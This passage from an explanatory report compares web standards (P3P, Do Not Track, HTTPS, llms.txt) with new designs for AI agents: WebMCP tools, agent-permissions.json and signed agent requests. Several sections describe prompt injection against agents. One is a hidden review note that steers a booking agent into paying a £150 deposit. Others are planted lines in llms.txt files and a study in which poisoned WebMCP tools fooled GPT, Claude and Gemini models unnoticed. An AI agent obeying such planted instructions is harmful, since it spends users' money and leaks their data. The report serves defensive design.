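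Microsoft gave sites a reason to take part. By default, Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 blocked third-party cookies that had no compact policy. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people between sites. The browsers also blocked cookies whose codes indicated that they collected personal details without offering a choice.

Somebody had found a way around the browser's check before the P3P standard was final. A site would send codes that satisfied the browser, plus an extra code that meant "just kidding", which the browser would ignore. Lorrie Cranor (2002), who led the P3P working group, replied on its mailing list that this clearly violated the specification and that many people expected US regulators to consider it deceptive.

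Eight years later, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Some were typing mistakes, but Amazon's entire policy was the made-up code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had been "HONK". Another 2,756 sites used the same three codes:

```
CAO   visitors can see their contact details and some other data
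PSA   the site analyses visitors under pseudonyms
OUR   the site keeps the data to itself and its agents
```

The string does not state what data the site collects or how long it keeps that data, though the standard required both. It came from Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a fix for a cookie problem in Internet Explorer.

Internet Explorer accepted 98% of the invalid policies because it checked only for combinations of codes that conflicted with the user's settings. It ignored meaningless codes and did not check for missing ones. A site could therefore lose its cookies for disclosing a practice that the user's settings disallowed, even though a site that sent "HONK" kept them.

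Because a few large hosts repeated the same error across many sites, counting each domain only once lowers the error rate to 24%. But the automated check couldn't detect a false policy if it was well formed. A technical blog had recommended a string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of these sites by hand. They found no written privacy policy on half of them, and none of the written policies they did find properly matched the codes.

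Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission hadn't acted against anyone for posting a false one. In 2012 Google was sending "This is not a P3P policy!" in place of the codes, and Internet Explorer also accepted this. Microsoft later removed P3P support in Windows 10. Cranor concluded that future privacy standards were also unlikely to succeed without adequate incentives and enforcement.

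### Why Do Not Track failed

With Do Not Track, a visitor's browser sent each site the line `DNT: 1`, which asked the site not to track the visitor. A W3C group began work on the standard in September 2011, according to LWN, a technology news site.

The W3C group never required sites to honour a Do Not Track request. Its final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defined how a site could announce that it complied but left open what it had to do to comply. Visitors also couldn't see what happened to their data on a company's servers, so they had no good way to catch a site that falsely claimed to comply.

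Sites had little reason to honour Do Not Track voluntarily, because tracking made their advertising more valuable. If 2% of visitors sent the signal, honouring it would cost a site very little but protect few people. If most visitors sent it, the site could lose much of its income from targeted advertising. This conflict became acute in 2012, when Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting didn't express anyone's choice. The W3C working group agreed, and its specification required browsers to leave the signal off until the user chose it. The Digital Advertising Alliance still quit the group in September 2013, as the National Law Review noted.

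W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019, saying that too few sites and browsers had deployed the standard and that nobody had indicated plans to support it. Firefox has since removed the setting, and Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* direct users to Global Privacy Control instead.

Global Privacy Control is nearly the same thing technically, a short signal asking a site not to sell or share the visitor's data, but California law requires businesses to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. From January 2027 every browser maker must offer an easy-to-find setting that sends such a signal, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Stronger Privacy for Californians*. Websites are still legally required to act on the signal, as the law firm BCLP points out in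 *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the Adtech Ecosystem*.

Some browser makers stopped relying on sites to honor Do Not Track requests. Since March 2020, Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default, which limits tracking even by sites that would have ignored the request, though it doesn't stop every method of tracking.

### How HTTPS became normal

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so a stranger on the same café network can't read or alter it. The site also presents a certificate, which lets the browser confirm it has reached the domain in the address bar. For most of the web's history, owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Banks and shops did this, but many other sites went without HTTPS.

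Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit whose founders included people from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015 and issued certificates for free. Its main technical contribution was to automate the process:

1. Software on the website's server asks for a certificate for its domain.
2. Let's Encrypt sends back a random value and tells the software where on the site to publish it.
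3. Let's Encrypt visits the site and checks for the value, which shows that whoever asked controls the domain.
4. It signs a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

By February 2020, Let's Encrypt was serving about 192 million websites on an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. Sponsors and donors paid for the service, and hosting companies often set it up without the site owner doing anything.

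Browsers and search engines meanwhile made it costly to do without HTTPS. Google began giving encrypted sites a slight advantage in search rankings in 2014. In January 2017 Chrome started marking unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Mozilla's data from Firefox, which Let's Encrypt published over these years, shows the change:

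| Date | Page loads over HTTPS in Firefox |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Under 40% |
| December 2016 | 46% |
| December 2017 | 67% |
| December 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Google's figures for Chrome, which cover different users, levelled off at 95% to 99% around 2020. The fastest growth in the table came in 2017, when the first warnings appeared, but Let's Encrypt was also growing quickly that year, so the data can't separate the two effects. The warnings and free certificates probably reinforced each other. Warnings would have been unfair to small sites if certificates had still been expensive, and many owners wouldn't have bothered with a free certificate if browsers had kept treating unencrypted pages as normal.

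HTTPS also avoided P3P's main weakness, because a site can't get the protection by sending a made-up code. The browser checks the certificate mathematically and shows a full-page warning if it doesn't match the domain. The companies that issue certificates can still make mistakes. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false Google certificate that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Chrome now requires issuers to record new certificates in public logs, where domain owners can look for false ones.

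HTTPS protects the connection but does not show that the site is honest. A fraudster can prove that he controls his own domain as easily as an honest business can. By the end of 2019, about three-quarters of phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The hidden note about a £150 seat deposit would also reach the traveller's agent unchanged over an encrypted connection.

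### Llms.txt, a file that few agents read

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. It is a short guide to a site for language models, which otherwise have to pick through menus and page code:

```
# Example Air
> Flights between the UK and Portugal.

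## Booking
- [Fares](/fares.md): current prices by route
- [Baggage](/baggage.md): sizes and fees
```

Unlike robots.txt, llms.txt contains no requests to stay out of a site. *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that a second version of the specification added a standard way to point agents to plain-text copies of pages.

Originality.ai, a content-checking company that tracks more than 3 million websites, found 4,088 llms.txt files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026. Despite this 8.8-fold increase, only about 1.2% of the sites had the file. The increase is often cited together with a finding that 97% of the files received no requests from AI, but PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026) explains that the two figures come from unrelated studies.

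*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, examined traffic to 137,210 domains that use the company's analytics. About 38,000 of them had an llms.txt file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests. The rest received about 22,000, of which 19.5% came from named AI tools, or about one AI request for every nine of the 38,000 files. AI bots never requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist, which suggests that they open one only when a link or an instruction leads them to it.

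Estimates of llms.txt adoption vary because the studies count different kinds of sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) uses a random sample of sites its crawler can reach. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) covers companies that offer APIs.

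| Sites counted | Date | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai's tracker | May 2026 | About 1.2% |
| Fortune 500 companies | March 2026 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 most popular sites | November 2026 | 11.3% |
| Common Crawl's random sample | July 2026 | 11.7% |
| Ahrefs customers | May 2026 | 28% |
| Providers of programming interfaces | November 2026 | 28% |

The last group has the best reason to publish an llms.txt file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all provide one for their own developer documentation, although none of them tells ordinary site owners to rely on it. Google's John Mueller called the file a "temporary crutch" for coding tools. The request data partly supports him, since Anthropic's coding agent opened llms.txt files more often than any AI search or assistant bot.

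Many owners probably don't know they have the file. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of them and found that templates had produced 68%, including 41% from the website builder Wix alone. Almost a quarter contained no links, although the format's main purpose is to list links. GoDaddy's files for unused domains followed the basic structure but contained only an advertisement for the domain.

Some files also had wrong information about their own sites. In 32 of them, the owner had written that Common Crawl's crawler should stay out, but of the 31 sites whose robots.txt files Common Crawl could check, none blocked the crawler from the whole site. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product. Only four had genuine prompt injections of the most serious kind, including one that told the model to bark like a dog, and technical people seemed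 to have planted all four to make a point.

Attackers have little to gain from a file that hardly anyone reads, so this low number may rise if the file becomes more widely read. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) warns that an agent is most likely to open the file when someone has asked it about the company, which is when a planted line would do the most damage.

### What made the difference

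The standards that spread rewarded sites directly, were easy to adopt, and had a powerful intermediary that could check whether sites complied.

| Standard | Reward to the site | Cost to the site | Who enforced it | Could software catch a false statement? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Web | None until others joined | High | Nobody | Rarely | Specialist databases |
| Schema.org | Better search listing | Low with a plugin | Search engines | Prices often, reviews rarely | About half of pages, with similar formats |
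| P3P | Browser accepts its cookies | Low if copied | Internet Explorer, weakly | Errors yes, lies rarely | 48 of the top 100 sites in 2010 |
| Do Not Track | None | Lost advertising income | Nobody | Rarely | Few sites honoured it |
| HTTPS | No warning, slightly better ranking | Low since 2015 | Browsers | Yes | 81% of Firefox page loads by 2020 |
| llms.txt | Little so far | Low with a plugin | Nobody | Sometimes, but few check | 11% of the top 10,000 sites |

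P3P is the most useful warning for AI safety. It had a reward, an easy way to comply and a browser that most people used, which together got compact policies onto nearly half of the top sites. But the browser didn't check whether the policies were true, so it rewarded sites for sending the codes whether or not they protected anyone's privacy. Leon and colleagues thought stricter checks would have pushed sites to fix their errors, but might also have led to errors that were harder to detect.

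Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Robots.txt spread for decades without an enforcer, which Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, attribute partly to its being easy for both sites and crawlers to adopt. They accept that a published file can't create shared interests and only helps parties coordinate when they already have them, as site owners and search engines do.

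A promise that a website contains no hidden instructions would have the same problem as P3P. If makers of agents rewarded sites for publishing the promise, dishonest sites would publish it too, and an honest comparison site might publish it without knowing what its reviewers had posted. A labelled price is a better candidate for a standard because an agent can compare it with the amount at checkout and stop if they differ.

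The companies behind popular agents could also penalise unsafe sites, as browser makers did, but they would have to wait until many sites had adopted the safety standard. When Chrome began warning about every unencrypted page, more than two-thirds of page loads in Firefox already used HTTPS. An agent that refused to visit any site without a new safety standard would be unable to use most of the web at first, and its users could switch to a less strict agent.

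## Websites that publish tools and permissions for agents

An airline has little to gain from promising that its pages contain no hidden instructions, but it may want to publish a booking tool if it brings in customers who use agents. Two recent designs depend on that incentive. WebMCP lets a web page offer named operations that agents can use instead of its buttons. The other, agent-permissions.json, is a file that lists what agents may click on a site, how often, and when a person must confirm. Both rely on website owners, who are third parties, to build part of the protection.

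### The proposal to build the web for agents

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argued that agents struggle on websites because the pages are designed for people. A screenshot leaves out anything inside a closed menu. The page's full code includes the menu, but also a lot that only affects how the page looks, and on some pages it exceeds a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading such a page at each of 20 steps would cost about $40 for one task.

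That is close to a worst case. Later the same year, *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents that shopped on four simulated websites by reading the shorter accessibility tree. The average task cost $0.52.

Lù and colleagues proposed an "Agentic Web Interface", a version of each site made for agents, and gave six principles for designing one:

- Standardized: the same action works the same way on every site.
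- Human-centric: the user keeps control, and can pause the agent or change the task.
- Safe: access controls and other defences protect users and sites from malicious agents and malicious content.
- Optimal representations: the agent receives the information it needs and nothing else.
- Efficient to host: agents don't add to the site's computing load.
- Developer-friendly: the interface works with the software a site already runs.

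They also suggested an access control list for agents and a task queue. The list could let the traveller's agent search and choose a seat but not see her card number, and could require her confirmation before the agent deletes her account. The queue would limit how many agents use a site at once. If the airline allowed 50, the next agent would wait for a free slot while human customers used the site as usual. The queue gives the airline a reason to build the interface, because the airline would spend less effort coping with automated traffic.

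Lù and colleagues chose not to build a prototype because they wanted website developers, users and researchers to work out the design together. Their paper therefore has no evidence on what such an interface would cost an airline or whether the access controls would stop an attack.

### How a page offers tools through WebMCP

WebMCP's main idea comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Under MCP, the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, the software sends the call, and the server returns a result.

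MCP standardises these messages but leaves each company to design its own tools. Lù and colleagues compare two sites that store code. To fetch a file, an agent gives GitHub the project's owner and name, but it may have to give GitLab a project number. An agent comparing two airlines could face similar differences between their tools.

WebMCP moves the tools from a company's server into the web page. Here is how the airline might declare its flight search, in simplified form:

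```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name:         "search_flights",
  description:  "Find flights between two airports on one date",
  inputSchema:  { from: airport code, to: airport code, date: date },
  annotations:  { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute:      runSearch
})
```

The last line names a function in the airline's own code. The line above it labels the tool as one that only reads data. The booking then goes like this:

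1. The traveller's browser opens the airline's page, and the page registers `search_flights` and a second tool, `book_flight`.
2. The browser gives the model each tool's name, description and inputs.
3. The model proposes a search from MAN to LIS on 2027-03-12.
4. The browser runs the airline's function, which returns a list of flights and prices.
5. The model chooses a flight and proposes a call to `book_flight`. The airline's function can have the browser ask the traveller to confirm before it charges her card.

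Without these tools, the agent would have to find the right boxes, open the calendar, move forward to March and click on the 12th, and it could make a mistake at any step. A site with an ordinary search form can also skip the JavaScript and add a few annotations to the form, and the browser will turn the form into a tool.

WebMCP is less closely related to MCP than its name suggests. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* explains that an MCP server can work with no browser open. WebMCP needs an open tab, so a traveller can watch the booking happen on the airline's page, but an agent has to visit a page to find out whether it has any tools.

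### How a permission file limits clicks

Marro and colleagues designed agent-permissions.json for rules that robots.txt can't express. They use a travel site as an example: an assistant may check seat availability, but may not confirm or pay for a booking without human approval. The airline's file might include these two rules:

```
{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
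  "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10,
                                 "window_seconds": 3600 } } }

{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
```

Each selector identifies a part of the page, here the search form or the "Pay" button. An agent may submit the search form up to ten times an hour, and may press "Pay" only after a person agrees.

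The agent's software downloads the file from a standard address on the site. Each time the model proposes a click, the software that controls the browser checks the rules and blocks the click if they forbid it. The check runs in ordinary code, so it works even if the model has obeyed a hidden instruction, and the airline's rule then protects the traveller as well as the airline.

Some rules don't correspond to any one button. The airline may want to forbid bulk bookings, for example, or require agents to identify themselves in the usernames they create. The file lists these rules separately, in ordinary language, and the agent's software passes them to the model as guidance, so compliance again depends on the model. The file can also point agents to an MCP server, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

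The limit of ten searches an hour doesn't cap the total number the airline receives, because each agent counts only its own requests. If 1,000 travellers' agents each search ten times an hour, the airline gets 10,000 searches an hour. A queue run by the airline would cap the total, but only if the airline can tell which visitors are agents.

### When the site is honest and when it isn't

On an honest site, a declared tool makes mistakes less likely. An agent filling in a form might read 12/03 as 3 December, but `search_flights` takes one date in a fixed format. The model can still supply the wrong date in the right format, and typed values in CaMeL have the same limit.

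An honest site's tools can also return an attacker's text. If the comparison site offers a tool called `get_reviews`, the hidden note about a £150 seat deposit comes back with the reviews. Google (2026) advises site owners to label such tools as returning untrusted content, so that agents treat the results with more suspicion. A tool that returned only flight numbers and prices would keep the note away from the model, as long as the agent didn't also read the rest of the page.

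A hostile site writes its own tool names, descriptions and labels. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes an objection from the team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, that according to the specification itself there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". A fake airline could describe a tool as "hold a seat for free" and have it charge £150. The browser can check that the declaration has the right form, but not that it is true. P3P's privacy codes had the same problem.

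Google (2026) separately advises people who build agents to treat every tool as one that changes something, unless its description or read-only label clearly indicates otherwise. The site writes both the description and the label, so an agent that skips confirmation because a tool is labelled read-only lets the site decide whether the traveller gets asked. The deployer's £200 spending limit doesn't have this weakness, because the site has no control over it.

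Honest sites also run other companies' code, such as advertising and analytics scripts. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) notes that WebMCP sets no explicit trust boundary between these scripts and the site's own program, so an advertising script could register a tool too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond when an attacker controls one of these scripts. When the script replaced a site's own tool with a false one, all three models used the false tool in the great majority of runs. When it instead added an extra tool with a misleading description, the results varied much more between models. Most of the users' tasks still finished normally in those runs, so a user might never notice the attack.

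Better training would probably help against misleading tool descriptions, but it is less likely to help against a replaced tool, because the model may have nothing to compare the replacement with. Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers tie each tool to its source and log which tools scripts register and which ones agents call. This would put the work on browser makers. An attacker who controls a script on a checkout page can already copy the card number that a human customer types in. Agents add to the danger because they may also hold information from the user's email or other sites.

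Marro and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents a malicious agent from ignoring the permission file. They want sites to focus on blocking agents that break the rules instead of blocking agents in general. A dishonest site could use the ordinary-language part of the file for prompt injection, so they recommend that agents treat that part as untrusted text.

Engineers disagree about whether a new web standard must solve these problems before browsers adopt it. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records the debate in the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, argued that agents already leak data and obey hidden instructions on ordinary pages, and that no web page feature can stop an agent from typing private information into the wrong site. Matthew Atkinson, a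 TAG member, replied that a feature built into the web should improve the current situation, and that adding WebMCP with its security problems unresolved would make things worse.

Farolino is right that most of the protection has to come from the agent's software. Google's own advice supports him, since the company tells agent builders to restrict which sites an agent can contact during a task, limit how much text a tool can return, and confirm actions with the user. WebMCP is therefore mainly a way to make agents more reliable, and sites that adopt it shouldn't expect much security from it.

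### Agents with structured tools and agents on ordinary pages

Steiner and colleagues gave the same 91 shopping tasks to four groups of agents, each of which used the four simulated shops in a different way. The first group read and clicked ordinary pages. The second called each shop's own MCP tools. The third used NLWeb, a Microsoft design that lets agents query a shop in plain language and get back data labelled with schema.org's vocabulary. The fourth searched an index that the researchers had built beforehand from copies of the shops' pages, and placed orders with ready-made functions. The table gives averages over four models from 2025.

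| How the agent reached the shop | Tasks completed exactly | F1 score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP tools | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Index of copied pages | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |

The F1 score gives partial credit. If *P* is the share of the agent's answers that were correct and *R* is the share of all correct answers that it found, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If an agent returns four products, and three of them are among the six correct ones, *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6.

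Agents using structured tools through MCP were almost five times as fast as agents on ordinary pages and cost about half as much, but completed only five percentage points more of the tasks. Their advantage was largest when they had to put products in a basket or check out, where F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.92. These tasks are the closest to booking a flight, though there were only about 15. On vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suited to working away from home, agents on ordinary pages did slightly better than MCP agents (0.63 against 0.59), so browsing may help when the user hasn't said exactly what she wants.

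Part of the gain may have come from better search rather than from the tools. The MCP agents searched an index that matched products by meaning, while the agents on ordinary pages used the shops' own search boxes. The group with the best average didn't need the shops to publish search tools, but it did need permission, or at least the ability, to copy their pages.

Companies that promote WebMCP report bigger savings. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark, told the TAG that agents working through the page used about five to ten times as many tokens and took four to five times as long as agents with WebMCP. Steiner and colleagues found a similar difference in time between ordinary pages and MCP, but agents using ordinary pages needed only 1.7 times as many tokens.

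Structured tools don't always reduce the number of tokens or calls a model uses. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared MCP with a command line, where the model types text commands. MCP used more tokens on some tasks and fewer on others. In one simulated environment, the small open model Qwen3-14B made 57.1 calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line.

None of these experiments compared how often attacks succeed through tools and through ordinary pages. Levin argued that a dedicated interface should be safer because the agent reads less untrusted text, which is plausible for a tool that returns only prices. But Lee and colleagues tested attacks only on pages with WebMCP tools, so their results can't show whether those pages are safer than ordinary ones.

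### The argument that capable agents don't need new interfaces

If an agent can use any page a person can, neither the airline nor the many site owners who will never hear of WebMCP have to build anything. The history of the Semantic Web supports this view, since language models learned to read ordinary pages without its special markup.

Steiner and colleagues' results partly support it. On searches for a specific product using ordinary pages, GPT-4.1 completed 52% of tasks and GPT-5, released four months later, completed 74%. Today's models are several releases newer and would probably do better still. But GPT-5 used more than twice as many tokens as GPT-4.1 and took 624 seconds per task, compared with 92 for GPT-4.1.

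Apple's WebKit team argues that when an agent can't work out how to use a site, the site's own markup has a gap (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). The team wants site owners to fix the gap in HTML and ARIA, which would help people and assistive technology as well as agents. Owners would still have work to do, but they would do it once for everyone. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes that sites publish a second version of their content for agents while the web moves to a new format.

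The TAG shares some of Apple's worry. In an interim comment on 26 October 2026, it warned that WebMCP could lead to a "web for agents", where people can no longer use some sites in the normal way. Some of its members also feared that site owners would lose a reason to make their pages accessible.

Farolino (2026) replied that Apple doesn't follow this advice in its own products. He said Siri operates Mac apps only through App Intents, a list of actions that each app declares, even though Mac apps are known for being accessible. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's online shops, added that HTML has no vocabulary for most of what his tools do, such as searching a shop's policies or showing another version of a product. Defining one would take years and still wouldn't cover every kind of site.

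Apple's argument is good for buttons, forms and menus, which account for many of the failures that agents and blind visitors share, but it is weaker for actions that HTML cannot describe. Even a more capable agent also can't determine from a page's controls what the site's owner permits. For example, a "Pay" button doesn't show whether an airline accepts bookings by software. A capable model could get this information from a notice in plain English, so the airline may not need a special file. The advantage of agent-permissions.json is that ordinary code can enforce the rule when the model misreads or ignores the notice.

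### Who has adopted these designs and who pays

WebMCP is still an experiment. Since Chrome 149, Google has let websites test it with real visitors through an origin trial, in which a site registers its domain and Chrome turns the feature on there (Google, 2026). Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a similar trial in Edge that was due to expire on 17 November 2026. Apple's WebKit team opposed the proposal in June. Mozilla has shown interest and was still discussing changes with the designers in October.

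The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft specification states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one, although W3C has considered giving the work to a formal working group. The draft names the function that asks a user to confirm an action but does not yet specify its steps. In its October comment, the TAG did not give a verdict. It acknowledged that WebMCP addresses real problems of speed and cost, listed concerns to resolve before browsers release it, and suggested a new name, such as "Tools".

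Farolino reported in August that pages in the Chrome trial had registered JavaScript tools more than 172 million times. A page can register its tools again each time it loads, so this total doesn't show how many websites have tools. If a typical page has six tools, the total would represent about 29 million page loads, and a large company like Shopify could account for many of them. The total also doesn't show how often agents used the tools. Farolino reported about 20,000 registrations through annotated forms, but minutes of a meeting that week mention "a couple million", so at least one of the figures is wrong.

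Google and Microsoft pay for most of the work on the standard. *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) describes them as working on it closely together. Both sell agents that run in their browsers, so they have a commercial reason to pay. Software suppliers are taking on some of the work for site owners. Shopify builds the tools for its merchants, and The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reports experimental support at Cloudflare and in Angular, a popular framework for building web applications.

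An airline with its own booking system would have to do the work itself. Google warns that complex sites will probably need restructuring or extra code. The airline would then have to keep its tool descriptions accurate as the site changes, and test the tools with different agents, because models can interpret the same description differently. At an August meeting of the group behind the specification, Weiss said developers need to know which agents their visitors use so they can test with the right ones, but he wasn't sure browsers could supply enough detail about this (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026).

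Much of the direct saving from these tools goes to the agents' operators or users, not to the website. At the prices Steiner and colleagues measured, an MCP agent cost $0.25 less per task than an agent using ordinary pages. If 1,000 agents visited a shop each month, the saving would be about $250, and the shop would get none of it. The shop gains only if the tools bring in extra sales or reduce the load on its servers, and Steiner and colleagues did not measure either.

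Marro and colleagues tried to make agent-permissions.json much easier to adopt. They wrote a program that generates the file from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account", and a Python library that lets an agent's software read and apply the rules. A small site could publish the file without new infrastructure. They expect it to suit shops and booking sites better than sites that rely on advertising, which can lose money even when agents behave well. The file's success depends mostly on the few groups that maintain popular agent software. If they build in the checks and leave them on by default, a deployer would have to deliberately choose to ignore an airline's rules.

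## Requiring agents to identify themselves, and Amazon v. Perplexity

An airline that allows each agent ten searches an hour can't check whether agents keep to the limit unless it knows which requests come from the same agent. If it also knows each agent's operator (the company or person running it), it can admit agents that have behaved well, block one with a known security flaw, and contact somebody when an agent books 40 seats by mistake. The airline may also want to know whom an agent is acting for, so that it can show a frequent flyer's discounts only to her own agent.

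Most software still identifies itself through the User-Agent header, a line of text that its developers can set to anything. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many websites search this line for a familiar name and turn off features for browsers they don't recognise. Browser makers responded by copying one another, so Chrome's line also contains the names Mozilla and Safari. Vivaldi, a smaller browser built on the same code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's line unchanged.

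### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to each request. The operator signs with a private key that it keeps secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. Suppose a company at agent.example runs the traveller's agent:

1. The company publishes its public key in a file at a standard address on its own domain.
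2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, the company's software signs parts of the request, such as the airline's domain and the page's path. It also signs an expiry time and a nonce, a random value for one use only.
3. The airline's server reads the domain agent.example in the request, downloads the public key from there and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. The server checks the signature against the key. The check fails if someone else made the signature or changed a signed part on the way. The server can also reject a request that has expired or that reuses a nonce.
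5. The airline applies whatever rule it has for agent.example, which might be to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
GET /flights
Signature-Agent:  "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input:  signed parts: method, domain, path, signature-agent
                  expires: 09:05   nonce: 8f2c91   key: poqkLGi...
Signature:        jdq0SqOwHdyHr9...
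```

A scraper can still write "agent.example" in its request, but it can't produce the signature without the company's private key.

The signature identifies the company and leaves out the traveller. A delegation token can add her. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, proposes one that the user's identity provider (a service that already handles her logins) would issue to the agent before the visit:

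```
user:      pseudonym 7f3a, different at every site
agent:     agent.example
site:      airline.example
permits:   read member fares
expires:   09:30 today
```

The token works like the scoped calendar credential, except that it also names the one operator allowed to use it, so a thief without that operator's signing key can't use it. The airline learns that a member's agent has arrived without learning which member. If the member buys a ticket, she has to give her name anyway, and a token for that step could include it.

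A signature is evidence of where a request came from, not of whether the agent is behaving well. If the traveller's agent obeys the hidden note and sends £150 to the attacker, it will sign that request correctly too. An operator can also sign a false statement about its purpose. As Chowdhury puts it, the signature then proves who made the statement and that nobody altered it, but not that it is true. A fraudster can buy a domain, publish a key and pass every check, much as phishing sites obtained valid HTTPS certificates. The signature becomes useful once a site has some record of an operator's behaviour, because the operator can no longer blame an impostor.

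On 1 September 2026, the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the protocol as a draft that it intends to make a standard. The draft does not cover permissions, delegation or a vocabulary for stating an agent's purpose. A companion draft describes a card on which an operator can list its agent's purpose and expected request rate. According to Chowdhury, a format for this kind of delegation token falls outside the charters of both this group and the IETF's group on AI preferences.

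Some companies started signing their agents' requests before there was a standard. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. Later that year, Amazon's cloud division added Web Bot Auth to a browser it rents to agent developers. Cloudflare also supports Web Bot Auth. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and asked for comments on how existing standards, such as OAuth, could apply.

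### Adding terms, prices and receipts

Once a site knows who is asking, it can set different conditions for different visitors. Chowdhury, an independent researcher, designed terms.txt to do this on a site's own server, because the systems that enforce such conditions today require the site to send its traffic through a company like Cloudflare. A newspaper might publish this file, simplified from one of Chowdhury's examples:

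```
Path: /articles/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search     allow
Purpose: agent      allow
Purpose: train-ai   charge 0.002 USD/request

Path: /premium/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: agent      charge 0.01 USD/request
Purpose: train-ai   deny
```

The file is only a notice, like robots.txt, but the newspaper's server enforces it. An agent signs its request, including a statement of its purpose, and attaches a delegation token or a prepaid voucher if the page requires one. The server returns the page, a price, or a refusal. It also sends the agent a signed receipt with each page, recording the operator, the stated purpose and the terms. If an operator said it would only quote from an article and later published the whole text, the newspaper would have evidence of what the operator had agreed to.

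No receipt can show whether the operator trained a model on the page, and Chowdhury accepts that this remains a matter for contracts. Under the example file, a company that honestly declares it is collecting articles for training also pays $2,000 for a million requests, while one that doesn't sign reads the same articles free. The newspaper could require signatures for every page, but ordinary browsers don't send them, so human readers would have to log in. Chowdhury proposes making signing worthwhile by reserving paid articles and subscribers' benefits for agents that sign.

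The checks themselves cost little. Chowdhury built a working version in about 600 lines of code and measured how much time it added to each request:

| Request | Added time |
|---|---|
| Unsigned, open page | 0.015 ms |
| Signature check only | 0.201 ms |
| Forged signature, refused | 0.212 ms |
| Signed search crawler, with receipt | 0.339 ms |
| Agent with delegation token, with receipt | 0.494 ms |
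| Paid page, with receipt | 0.650 ms |

At 0.494 milliseconds each, a million agent visits a day would take about eight minutes of one processor's time. But the extra work lowers a server's peak capacity. On one shared processor, capacity fell from about 15,900 requests a second to between 1,400 and 3,000 for requests that passed the signature check. The tests ran on a single machine without encryption, and nobody has yet measured the system with real visitors. Deciding what to charge and persuading operators to pay will probably take more effort than the computing.

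### Amazon's complaint about Comet

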